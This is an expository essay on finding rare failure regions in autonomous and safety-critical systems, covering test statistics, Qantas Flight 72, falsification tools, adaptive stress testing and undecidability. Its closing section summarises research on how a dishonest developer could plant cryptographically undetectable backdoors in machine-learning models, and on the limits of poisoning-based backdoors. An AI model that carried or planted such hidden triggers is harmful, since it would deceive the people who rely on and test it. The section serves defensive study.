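| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 32 years |

Driving simulators probably can't run a thousand tests a second, and physical tests are even slower. At one test a minute, even the three-input failure would take nearly two years to find.

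The number of random tests needed to find a failure depends on how many inputs the failure involves, not how many the system has. If a system has 1,000 inputs and fails whenever one particular input is in its 1% band, random testing takes 100 tests on average to find the failure. Wider bands also reduce the number of tests. A failure that involves six inputs takes a trillion tests on average if each band covers 1% of its input's range, but a million if each covers 10%.

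Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that no failure in the reports they analysed needed more than six conditions at once. This is somewhat encouraging, and it is one motivation for combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few conditions at a time. However, the reports can only include failures that have happened, and a failure that needs eight unlikely conditions may not have happened yet.

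### Knowing the shape but not the place

Chen and Merkel's *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) considers a tester who knows the region's size, shape and orientation but not its location. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, this knowledge can at best about halve the expected number of tests needed to find the region.

If a program takes an input from 0 to 100 and fails only in a band 1 unit wide, random testing needs 100 tests on average to find the band, partly because some tests fall in places that earlier tests have ruled out. A tester who knows the width can test at intervals of 1 unit and is certain to hit the band within 100 tests. The band is equally likely to turn up early or late, so the average is about 50. No other plan is much better, because each passing test rules out only about 1% of the places where the band could be.

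The same reasoning works with more inputs. Each passing test rules out a share of the possible locations roughly equal to the failure rate. For the six-input failure, this cuts the average number of tests needed to find it from a trillion to half a trillion.

Chen and Merkel were surprised to find that some existing methods came close to this limit without such detailed assumptions. The best-known way of exploiting clustering is adaptive random testing, which places each new test as far as possible from the tests that have already passed. The method is controversial, and a critique called *Adaptive random testing* found that, with a small fixed number of tests, it is only slightly more likely than random testing to produce a failure. The critique concluded that the method is of little use in most situations without drastic improvement.

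The limit applies to testers who learn only whether each test passed or failed. Guided search can do better because it also measures how close each run came to failing.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests in a row. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

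After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The "95%" means that if the true rate were higher, all *n* tests would pass less than one time in 20. For example, 1,000 tests without a failure show that the rate is probably below 0.3%, and showing that it is probably below one in a million takes 3 million.

Random testing finds large trigger regions quickly. If the original braking rule were tested from 20 random starts, the chance of seeing no crash would be about one in a million. But a thousand random tests would have a 99.9% chance of missing a region that contains only one in a million starts.

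The rule also requires the tests to resemble real use and the system to stay the same throughout. If engineers change the software after the 900th test, they may introduce a trigger region that the first 900 tests could not have found.

### One failure in a billion hours

Under aircraft certification rules, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if its probability is below about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

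Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), with a slightly stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that the budget for testing such systems rarely covers more than ten copies.

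They then consider whether engineers could get round the problem by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet Butler and Finelli's target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

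Several teams can write the same program separately and let the system follow the majority, but different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, so that their trigger regions overlap only by chance, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Showing that the overlap is small enough also takes about as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is reliable.

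Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so it doesn't qualify.

Others have questioned how far the pessimism should go. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that doing so helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, though he accepts that it probably won't be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Both views are compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which concerns extremely low failure rates. Testing can support a claim of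 one failure in 10,000 hours, which may be enough for a warehouse robot with a good emergency stop.

### 275 million miles

Testing is less hopeless for fatal road accidents because they are more common. In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives RAND's figure.

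Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so they have almost certainly passed 275 million since. That distance doesn't complete RAND's test, which also requires no deaths and an unchanged system. Waymo changes its system, as it did after the San Francisco power cut. Its safety analysis also covers only Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, so it provides little evidence about driving in a Minnesota winter.

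Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so they provide better statistics. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. The comparison is the company's own, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

However, the cars can have a good average and still have a dangerous trigger region that they have seldom or never entered. The miles are also not fully independent tests, because the cars run similar software and can meet the same unusual conditions together. Before the power cut, a fleet-wide backlog of requests for help would have contributed almost nothing to Waymo's statistics, but that evening a backlog affected a large number of cars.

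### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, less severely.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years. Its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces both drops to the flight-control computers, which were responding to false data from one of three sensor units. Most of the false data did no harm, because the computers ordered a drop only when the errors arrived with a particular timing.

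The data concerned the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it is too large the aircraft stalls, so the computers push the nose down. They read all three units 25 times a second and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. They handled suspicious values like this:

1. If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the middle one of the three values, the computers stopped using new readings and relied on the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
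2. If a unit stayed out of line for more than a second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average of units 1 and 2 without checking it against unit 3 or limiting how far it could jump.

This procedure coped with a value that drifted, a value that jumped and stayed wrong, and a single brief spike. It failed if a spike shorter than one second started the waiting period and another spike was present when it ended. Airbus reproduced the first drop in simulation with a true angle of 2.3 degrees and a second spike of 50.6 degrees. The average was about 26 degrees, so the computers reacted as though the aircraft were about to stall. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect.

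The computers took 30 readings from each of three units in 1.2 seconds, or 90 numbers in total. A random search through sets of 90 numbers would have been very unlikely to find this failure. But the trigger region is easy to describe once someone thinks to measure the time between spikes.

The A330 and the related A340 had flown over 28 million hours since 1992 with no other known case. Airbus knew that many flights had spikes, but in its experience any one flight had very few, and a single spike could not cause the failure. On Flight 72, unit 1 malfunctioned and sent spikes repeatedly, and the aircraft pitched down twice within five minutes. The same unit had malfunctioned in the same way in 2006, apparently for half an hour, with no reported effect on the flight path. The probability of failure in use was therefore close to zero while the sensor units worked, but far higher once one developed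 this very rare fault.

The accident isn't a pure case of emergent behaviour, because a sensor unit was faulty. But the flight-control computers behaved as specified, and their design was intended to tolerate a faulty unit.

The ATSB calculated a rate of less than 3.6 in 100 million flight hours, which is below the certification guidance's recommended maximum of one in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure. This comparison is a little generous, since one event is weak evidence about a rate. With one failure in *n* hours, the 95% upper limit is about 4.7/*n*, or 1.7 in 10 million hours, which is slightly above the recommended maximum. Airbus's own target was stricter, at less than one in a billion. If the design had just met that target, the chance of at least one such event in 28 million hours would have been less than 3%.

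The flaw came from a fix to an earlier problem. During a test flight in December 1991, units 2 and 3, whose sensors were on the same side of the aircraft, were both temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the procedure and added the 1.2-second wait. It then tested the situation that had prompted the change and repeated earlier tests to check that nothing else had broken. According to the ATSB, nobody would realistically have tested two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting a problem there.

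The safety assessment did include the right outcome, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. But the only cause it identified was two sensor units giving wrong data at the same time, with an estimated probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The supplier's list of ways a unit could fail did not include repeated spikes.

Redundancy didn't help much either. Each flight-control computer had two channels that checked each other, with software written by different teams. But both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the flaw. The channels disagreed slightly because they sampled the data at different moments, which was enough to produce fault warnings but not to prevent the drops.

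Airbus has since redesigned the procedure again. The ATSB thinks Airbus engineers could probably have found the flaw in the early 1990s by working through every type of input in each mode, especially at the switch from the waiting period back to normal operation. That is a reasonable amount of work for one small procedure, but it would be much harder for a whole flight-control system.

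## Automated search for failures

A simulation can record both whether a robot hit a wall and how close it came. Search programs use that distance to choose the next test, so they often find a trigger region much sooner than random testing does.

### Falsification

Falsification is an automated search for a counterexample. A tool scores each run against the specification with a number called the robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if the run violates it. The further the number is from zero, the clearer the pass or failure. An optimiser then changes the inputs to push the number below zero.

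For the warehouse robot's specification, G(*d* > 0), the robustness is the smallest distance to the wall during the run. In general, "always" becomes a minimum over time and "eventually" becomes a maximum. If a specification has two parts joined by "and", its robustness is the lower of the two parts' values.

Suppose a designer sets the braking threshold at 2.95 metres, slightly below the safe value of 3. Only 5% of starting distances now lead to a crash, so random testing needs 20 tests on average to find one. A simple optimiser can do it in three. (The simulator lets the robot pass through the wall, so that the score can go negative.)

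1. From 6.4 metres, the robot stops 0.4 metres from the wall, so the score is 0.4.
2. From 6.3 metres, the score is 0.3.
3. A straight line through these scores reaches zero at 6 metres, so the optimiser tries slightly less, at 5.98. The robot takes a reading of 2.98 metres, carries on for another metre and starts to brake too late. The score is −0.02.

The optimiser's starting point was a little lucky. From 5.94 metres the robot brakes one reading earlier and stops 0.94 metres from the wall, so one of the safest scores lies right next to the trigger region. An optimiser that started at 5.9 metres would move away from that region. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) mentions tools that use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse score to escape traps like this.

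Scores in different units can also misdirect the search. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. In one run they peak at 100 and 4,700, leaving margins of 20 and 50. The combined score is the smaller margin, 20, so the search targets the car's speed, although the engine is only about 1% below its limit. Dividing each margin by its limit fixes this.

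If an input varies over time, such as the position of a throttle, the tool usually chooses values for it at a few evenly spaced moments and joins those values with a curve. Ten points are enough to describe 30 seconds of throttle movement and few enough to search. But no curve through ten points could reproduce the brief pairs of sensor spikes on Qantas Flight 72. Even with more points, the score would barely change until the optimiser had found both spikes.

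### Testing competitions

Researchers compare falsification tools in the annual ARCH-COMP competition. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tests language models as search tools on five of the competition's benchmarks. It reports that each tool gets ten runs per specification, with up to 1,500 simulations in each run. In a full run, random testing has about a 78% chance of hitting a trigger region that covers one input in 1,000.

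*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares its own tools with the entrants in the 2024 competition. The tools succeeded about equally often on nearly all the problems, but the average number of simulations they needed varied considerably. Most of the tools failed to find a counterexample for an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system or for the fuel-control problem AFC33. DTFal, one of the paper's own tools, found counterexamples for both. The comparison isn't independent, but others can easily check a counterexample.

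There are similar contests for robots and vehicles. *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition* describes a self-driving contest whose benchmark contains 32,580 simulated driving tests from three test generators. Running them all at a minute each would take more than three weeks, so the competing tools order the tests, and the contest measures how soon the first failure appears. In the 2026 drone contest at ICST, a software-testing conference, tools change the size and position of obstacles to make a simulated drone crash or stray from its path.

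### Adaptive stress testing

Failures are often easy to find. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, causing a collision that no driving software could avoid. Knowing which failures are likely is more useful, so adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

The method needs a probability for each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another driver's sudden braking. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the disturbances at each step, the aim is to maximise

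*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

on condition that the run ends in failure. For example, a collision that needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each is ten times as likely as one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001.

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Here the program plays the part of the environment and tries to make the system fail. It receives

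- log *p* at each step, which is a larger penalty for a less likely disturbance;
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure;
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if the run ends without one.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward favours likely sequences. The gap between the bonus and the miss penalty must be large enough that finding a failure takes priority over likelihood.

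Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which treats a run as a path through a tree. The search tries continuations at random, returns more often to branches that have produced high rewards, and still explores some branches it has rarely visited. With their settings, it has tried about 25 different continuations of a situation after visiting it 100 times.

The search chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying them, without access to the software's internal state. This was essential for the collision-avoidance software, because the researchers had only the compiled program.

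### Near misses between aircraft

That software was a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, which was the system involved in the Überlingen collision. Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They drew the starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow.

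An automated search for failures in ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, found a near collision in 18 of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. The search was steering the aircraft towards each other, so the 18% isn't an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about one in 5,700.

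Most of the near collisions had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first instruction but before the pilots reacted, so the aircraft that had been told to climb was then below the other. Several others required such aggressive flying that Lee and colleagues considered them extremely unlikely in practice.

The search also covered encounters with three aircraft and found near collisions in 25 out of 100. Some of these resulted from how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair exchanges messages to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level while they fly above and below it. In these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, and they converged without gaining vertical separation. Coordinating in pairs works for two aircraft but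 can fail for three. The developers already knew about this hazard, and the search confirmed it.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one of them fails. This helps engineers check whether a new version has introduced a problem. From 2,700 starting situations, the search produced 28 sequences in which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X did worse in some encounters with fast climbs or descents because it waits longer before giving an instruction, a delay that also reduces unnecessary alerts.

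### 4,394 failures in a flight planner

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the method to software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. They counted a failure whenever a turn's length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its radius and angle. The search chose waypoints and winds between San Francisco and Los Angeles.

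They compared it with random simulation, random samples of real routes, and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the inputs that scored best.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of real routes | 0 | None |
| Random simulation | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

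The count of 4,394 failures greatly overstates the search's success. Once the search finds a failure, it keeps producing variations to find a more likely one, so thousands of failures may share one cause. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row. The search reached its first failure only about twice as quickly as random simulation, a difference that could easily be luck.

Still, only the search found that two waypoints could also cause a failure when they were close together but not identical. In one case, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about 3 nautical miles beyond its intended end. Moss and colleagues did not test how the rest of the flight management system would handle such a path, so they couldn't say whether it would endanger an aircraft.

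### When the probabilities are uncertain

The "most likely" failure depends on the probabilities engineers supply. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) had no suitable road data, so they assumed that another car has a one-in-1,000 chance of a major slowdown at each step. A different assumption could change the order of the failures.

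They also wanted to find many kinds of failure, whereas ordinary adaptive stress testing concentrates on the most likely one. Their method estimates *v*, the probability of eventually failing from each situation, and then chooses each disturbance with a probability proportional to its original probability times the *v* of the situation it leads to. Suppose another car has a 1% chance of braking suddenly, and a collision follows 5% of the time if it brakes and 0.01% of the time if it doesn't. The guided simulation makes the car brake in about five runs out of six, because about five in six collisions follow sudden braking.

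Calculating *v* soon becomes impractical because of state space explosion. Corso and colleagues gave each car 900 possible states, so five cars have about 590 trillion joint states. They therefore analysed the tested car with one other car at a time and combined the results using a neural network. Pairwise analysis can miss interactions among three or more cars, so they trained the network to correct for these using simulations of the whole scene. The method found more failures than the comparison methods in both the two-car and five-car tests.

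Sometimes there is no sensible probability model. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a learned driving program on a simulated motorway, where the search controlled the eight nearest cars. Each car had five possible actions, giving 390,625 combinations at every step, and the drivers' choices depended on one another. The researchers asked people to label situations as dangerous, trained a classifier on the labels, and rewarded the search for reaching situations the classifier rated as dangerous. When the classifier was unsure, the search relied more on the distance to the car ahead.

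In one of the two test set-ups, the median share of unsafe moments in a failing run rose from 21% to 32%, with safety judged by a separate set of mathematical rules for driving. These failures involve more dangerous driving, but the method no longer indicates how likely they are.

### Learning a rule for the trigger region

A list of failing inputs doesn't tell an engineer what they have in common. A failure model does this with a readable rule, such as "if the throttle is low and the nose is down, the aircraft will not reach its altitude". Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, learned such rules in four stages:

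1. They ran an initial set of tests, added more of whichever outcome was rarer, and gave each test a score that was negative for a failure.
2. They trained several fast statistical models, called surrogates, to predict the score from the inputs, and used the most accurate one.
3. They generated new tests and simulated only the doubtful ones. If the surrogate predicted a score of 8 with a typical error of 2, they recorded a pass without running the test. If it predicted −1 with the same error, they ran the simulation and retrained the surrogates.
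4. They gave all the results to a program that learns "if … then fail" rules.

Skipping simulations matters when each one is slow. For one of the systems studied, which shares out internet traffic in a small office, each test took about four and a half minutes.

Across 16 requirements, the rules classified 83% of new random inputs correctly on average. They caught 88% of the failures, but 28% of the inputs they labelled as failures passed. Rules learned from ordinary random testing caught 83% of the failures, but 43% of the inputs they labelled as failures passed, so the main benefit was fewer false labels.

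The rules were especially useful for identifying spurious failures, which occur because the test breaks an assumption about how people will use the system. One rule for an aircraft's autopilot predicted failure if the pilot kept the nose well down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. Under those conditions, the aircraft could hardly meet the requirement to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. Jodat and colleagues used the aircraft's handbook to confirm that 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described spurious failures. They could not tell whether the other nine pointed to real faults.

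For the office network, an expert with more than 25 years' experience approved all seven rules as descriptions of overload. He was surprised by the rule that quality would suffer if three high-priority types of traffic together exceeded 75% of their combined maximum. The learning program could find this rule because Jodat and colleagues had given it sums of the traffic types as well as the individual amounts.

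Engineers should be careful about dismissing spurious failures, because the assumption a test violates may be wrong. Before Flight 72, for example, engineers could easily have rejected a test with repeated sensor spikes as unrealistic. Jodat and colleagues recommend safeguards against invalid inputs even when engineers learn nothing from those inputs about the system's main functions.

### Combinatorial testing

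Combinatorial testing instead chooses all the tests in advance. Suppose a system has three on/off switches. Testing every setting takes eight tests, but four are enough to cover every combination of settings for any two switches. One test has all the switches off, and the other three each have a different pair on and the third switch off.

The saving grows with the number of inputs. Ten on/off inputs have 1,024 settings, but 13 well-chosen tests cover every setting of every three inputs. There are 120 ways to choose three inputs and eight ways to set each three, which makes 960 three-way settings, and each test covers 120 of them. The 13 tests will reveal any failure that depends on three or fewer inputs, but may miss one that depends on four, since they can cover at most 2,730 of the 3,360 four-way settings.

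The case for testing combinations of only a few inputs rests largely on work at NIST, the US standards institute. As part of this work, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that no failure they analysed needed more than six conditions to trigger it. The failure reports they studied came from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Conventional programs like these make decisions through explicit conditions, and programmers seldom write a branch that depends on seven conditions at once.

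A learned image classifier has no such branches. Its output can depend on thousands of pixels together, so a mistake may involve far more than six inputs. The NIST finding therefore gives little reason to expect a limit of six for learned components. Engineers can still use the method to choose varied scenes, for example by combining different weather, lighting and obstacles, but they lose most of the reassurance the finding gave.

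The method also works poorly when only narrow ranges of input trigger a failure. If a failure requires three inputs to lie in bands that each cover 1% of their range, the tester has to divide each range into about 100 values. Covering every three-way combination then takes at least a million tests, which is no fewer than random testing needs on average.

### The gap between simulator and reality

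A simulator can produce failures that would not happen in reality. The simulator used for ACAS X left out the early traffic warnings that real pilots receive, so its simulated pilots made sudden manoeuvres towards other aircraft more often than real ones would. Lee and colleagues also found a near collision that began with the aircraft in such an odd arrangement that they weren't sure it could occur in flight. Search makes this problem worse than random testing does, because an optimiser selects for anything that lowers the score, including mistakes in the simulator.

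A search can also miss failures that the simulator does not reproduce. The sensors in the ACAS X tests had no noise, so the search could not find a near collision caused by a noisy reading. A simulator can miss a crash if its time step is too coarse. If it checks the warehouse robot's position only every half second, the robot moves a metre between checks, and the simulator may not detect a collision with a narrow post.

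Engineers can catch many failures that occur only in simulation by repeating each one in a more detailed simulator or on a test track. Real failures that the simulator misses are harder to catch, because there is no failing run to repeat. The study of 33 robot bugs showed that simple simulators can still be useful, but it covered only one robot and bugs already found in the field.

### Searches that find nothing

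In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. DTFal succeeded on the F-16 problem, where most other tools had found nothing, so searches do sometimes miss failures that exist. The 3/*n* rule doesn't help, because it assumes independent random tests, and an optimiser chooses each test using the results of earlier ones. Only an exhaustive method, such as checking every case in a limited family of scenarios, can establish that a model contains no failure.

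A search also needs a specified property, and it looks only for violations of that property. A search for warehouse robots with flat batteries would not have found the overloaded charging circuit, and a search for collisions involving a single Waymo car could not have found the backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut, however long it ran.

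## Why no general theory predicts the trigger regions

Engineers would rather calculate a trigger region than search for it, and for the warehouse robot they can. The arithmetic that gave a failure rate of one half for the 2.5-metre threshold works for any threshold *D* between 2 and 3 metres. The fraction of starting distances that lead to a crash is 3 − *D*, which engineers can calculate without testing.

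A general theory of trigger regions would be a method that takes any system, any environment and any property, and returns the inputs that make the system violate the property. No such method exists, and more effort or computing power would not produce one. Some of the reasons are theorems, while others depend on conjectures or on things that designers do not know. These reasons place quite different limits on what a less ambitious theory could do.

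### Undecidability

A problem is undecidable if no program can solve it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose a program *H* could always tell. Someone could then write a second program, *D*, that runs *H* on *D*'s own code, then loops for ever if *H* predicts that *D* will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that *D* will run for ever. *H* is wrong about *D* either way, so *H* cannot exist.

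In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that the difficulty extends to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, as with "never drives the robot into the wall". The proof for this property uses a controller that runs an arbitrary program *M*, keeps the robot parked while *M* is running, and drives it into the wall if *M* stops. A tool that could find the trigger region of any controller would return an empty region for this one if *M* runs forever, and a non-empty region if *M* stops. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

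Rice's theorem still allows useful tools. Sound verification methods return a region that is sometimes too large, and testing returns one that is sometimes too small. If every run of a controller ends, a search that tries every input in turn will eventually find a crash if one exists. But if there are infinitely many inputs and none causes a crash, the search never finishes, and nobody watching it can tell whether a later input will cause one.

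Howden (1976) proved a version of the theorem for testing in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*. He calls a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program contains one, so that passing every test proves the program correct. He showed that nobody can construct a strategy that produces a reliable set for every program.

A small change to the controller shows why. The controller now takes a number *n* as its input, runs *M* for only *n* steps, and crashes the robot if *M* has stopped by then. Every run ends, but if *M* stops after exactly a million steps, every test with *n* below a million passes. A strategy that could always determine how large an *n* to try would also solve the halting problem.

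No procedure finds a reliable set of tests for every program, even though such a set always exists. If the program is faulty, one failing input is enough, and if it is correct, any set will do.

Simpler programs can be difficult to test too. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) shows that even for very restricted classes of program, running every statement, branch and path at least once is far from enough to guarantee that there are no errors. For example, the warehouse robot's rule has two branches, "carry on" and "brake". With the original threshold, a single test starting at 5.5 metres runs both branches and ends safely.

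### Undecidability in physical systems

Rice's theorem is about programs, but a similar result holds for hybrid systems, which combine software with continuous motion. The software may have only a handful of modes, because a continuous quantity can act as its memory. To store the whole number *n*, place a robot 1/2ⁿ metres from a marker. Halving the distance adds one to *n*, doubling it subtracts one, and a distance of exactly 1 metre means that *n* is zero. Two counters like this and a finite list of instructions are enough to imitate any computer program. So no method can tell, for every hybrid system, whether it ever reaches an unsafe state. (A group of robots with no limit on its size can also act as unlimited memory, with similar consequences.)

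This proof assumes perfect precision. Storing the number 50 would require placing the robot at a distance of about half a proton's width, which no sensor could measure. Real noise would quickly destroy the memory, so one could argue that the theorem is irrelevant to real machines.

However, verification tools work on models, and models of motion usually use exact numbers. A tool can avoid the problem by allowing a margin of error, as reachability tools do, but it then raises some false alarms.

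### Real computers are finite

The halting problem also assumes unlimited memory. A real controller has a fixed amount, so it has a finite number of states, and a model checker could in principle visit all of them. Rice's theorem therefore does not strictly apply to any physical computer.

A finite set of states can still be too large to check exhaustively. Ten ordinary 32-bit numbers take up 320 bits, and even 300 bits have 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, which is more than 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion states a second would need more than 3 × 10⁶⁴ years to check them all.

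A clever method needn't visit states one at a time. The proof about the warehouse robot covers infinitely many distances in a few lines. Complexity theory studies the limits of such methods, including those for verifying neural networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) consider networks of ReLU nodes, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. They state that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete.

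This means anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but a method guaranteed to find one quickly whenever one exists would also give fast solutions to many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The difficulty is that each node can be either on or off. Once an engineer fixes which nodes are on, the network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can handle. But *n* nodes have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, and in the worst case a straightforward solver has to try them all.

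Even so, Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks with 300 such nodes each, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of the properties was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as a single layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The new tool could handle larger ones because it could ignore many of the nodes during the search.

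NP-completeness describes the hardest cases in a class, so the networks engineers care about may be much easier to verify. But engineers usually can't tell whether a network is one of the hard cases until they try to verify it. A network of three hundred nodes is tiny compared with modern image classifiers.

### Systems without shortcuts

Another argument starts from computational irreducibility, Zwirn's term for processes that nobody can predict without running them. It applies to trigger regions only if three doubtful claims are true: that irreducible processes exist, that some autonomous systems are among them, and that finding a trigger region requires predicting a system's behaviour in detail.

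In Zwirn's formal definition, an approximation can stand in for an earlier step if a program can turn it into the exact result in roughly 1/*n* of the time the whole computation of step *n* takes. If a process meets the definition, no program can reach step *n* faster than the fastest program that lists every step on the way.

So far, though, there are only unproven candidates. One, from the Game of Life, is the problem of numbering all the starting patterns and counting how many of the first *n* still have living cells after *n* steps. There seems to be no way to get this count without running the patterns, but no one has proved it.

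Mathematicians have proved that the ultimate fate of Game of Life patterns is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell, for every pattern, whether it will eventually die out. People sometimes confuse this with irreducibility, the idea that simulation is the only way to compute a pattern's future state. The proof concerns an unlimited future. A pattern's state after 1,000 steps is always computable, and undecidability doesn't show that computing it requires simulation.

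A weaker theorem shows that no single program can predict what every other program will do in *t* steps while taking far fewer than *t* steps itself. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Like Rice's theorem, this limits only methods that have to work on every program, so there may still be a shortcut for predicting a particular robot.

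Nobody has proved that any engineered system is irreducible. Most failures that investigators have explained have short descriptions, such as more requests than the remote workers could answer, or two sensor spikes 1.2 seconds apart. This is only weak evidence against irreducibility, because failures without a short description are less likely to get a published explanation.

Irreducibility is also only loosely related to how hard a trigger region is to find. If a system has only 1,000 possible inputs and each run takes a second, an engineer can map the whole region in about 17 minutes, even if the only way to learn the result of a run is to carry it out. Conversely, anyone can predict what a combination lock will do with a given combination, but finding the one that opens it may take years.

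### Triggers that someone has hidden

Cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are easy to solve with a secret key and hard to solve without it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer could use such problems to hide triggers in a model.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company could return a model that does well in the bank's tests but approves any application to which someone has made a small secret change. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a bank that can only run the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which the model's output differs from that of an honest version. This applies to any kind of model. In a stronger result, the bank can examine the whole model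 and its training data and still can't tell that anything is wrong, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of network.

These results apply even though the models are finite and each run is quick. A fast method that found any model's trigger region just by running the model would also break the cryptography. The results also affect guarantees of robustness, because a model could change its answer when any input is altered slightly, and no fast test could distinguish it from a model that never does.

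These proofs don't show that ordinary training produces triggers this hard to find, because they require someone to tamper with the model or with the randomness used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can influence training only through the labels on the examples. If training on a set of labelled examples installs a trigger rule in a model, then training is a way to learn the rule, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat it to recover the rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

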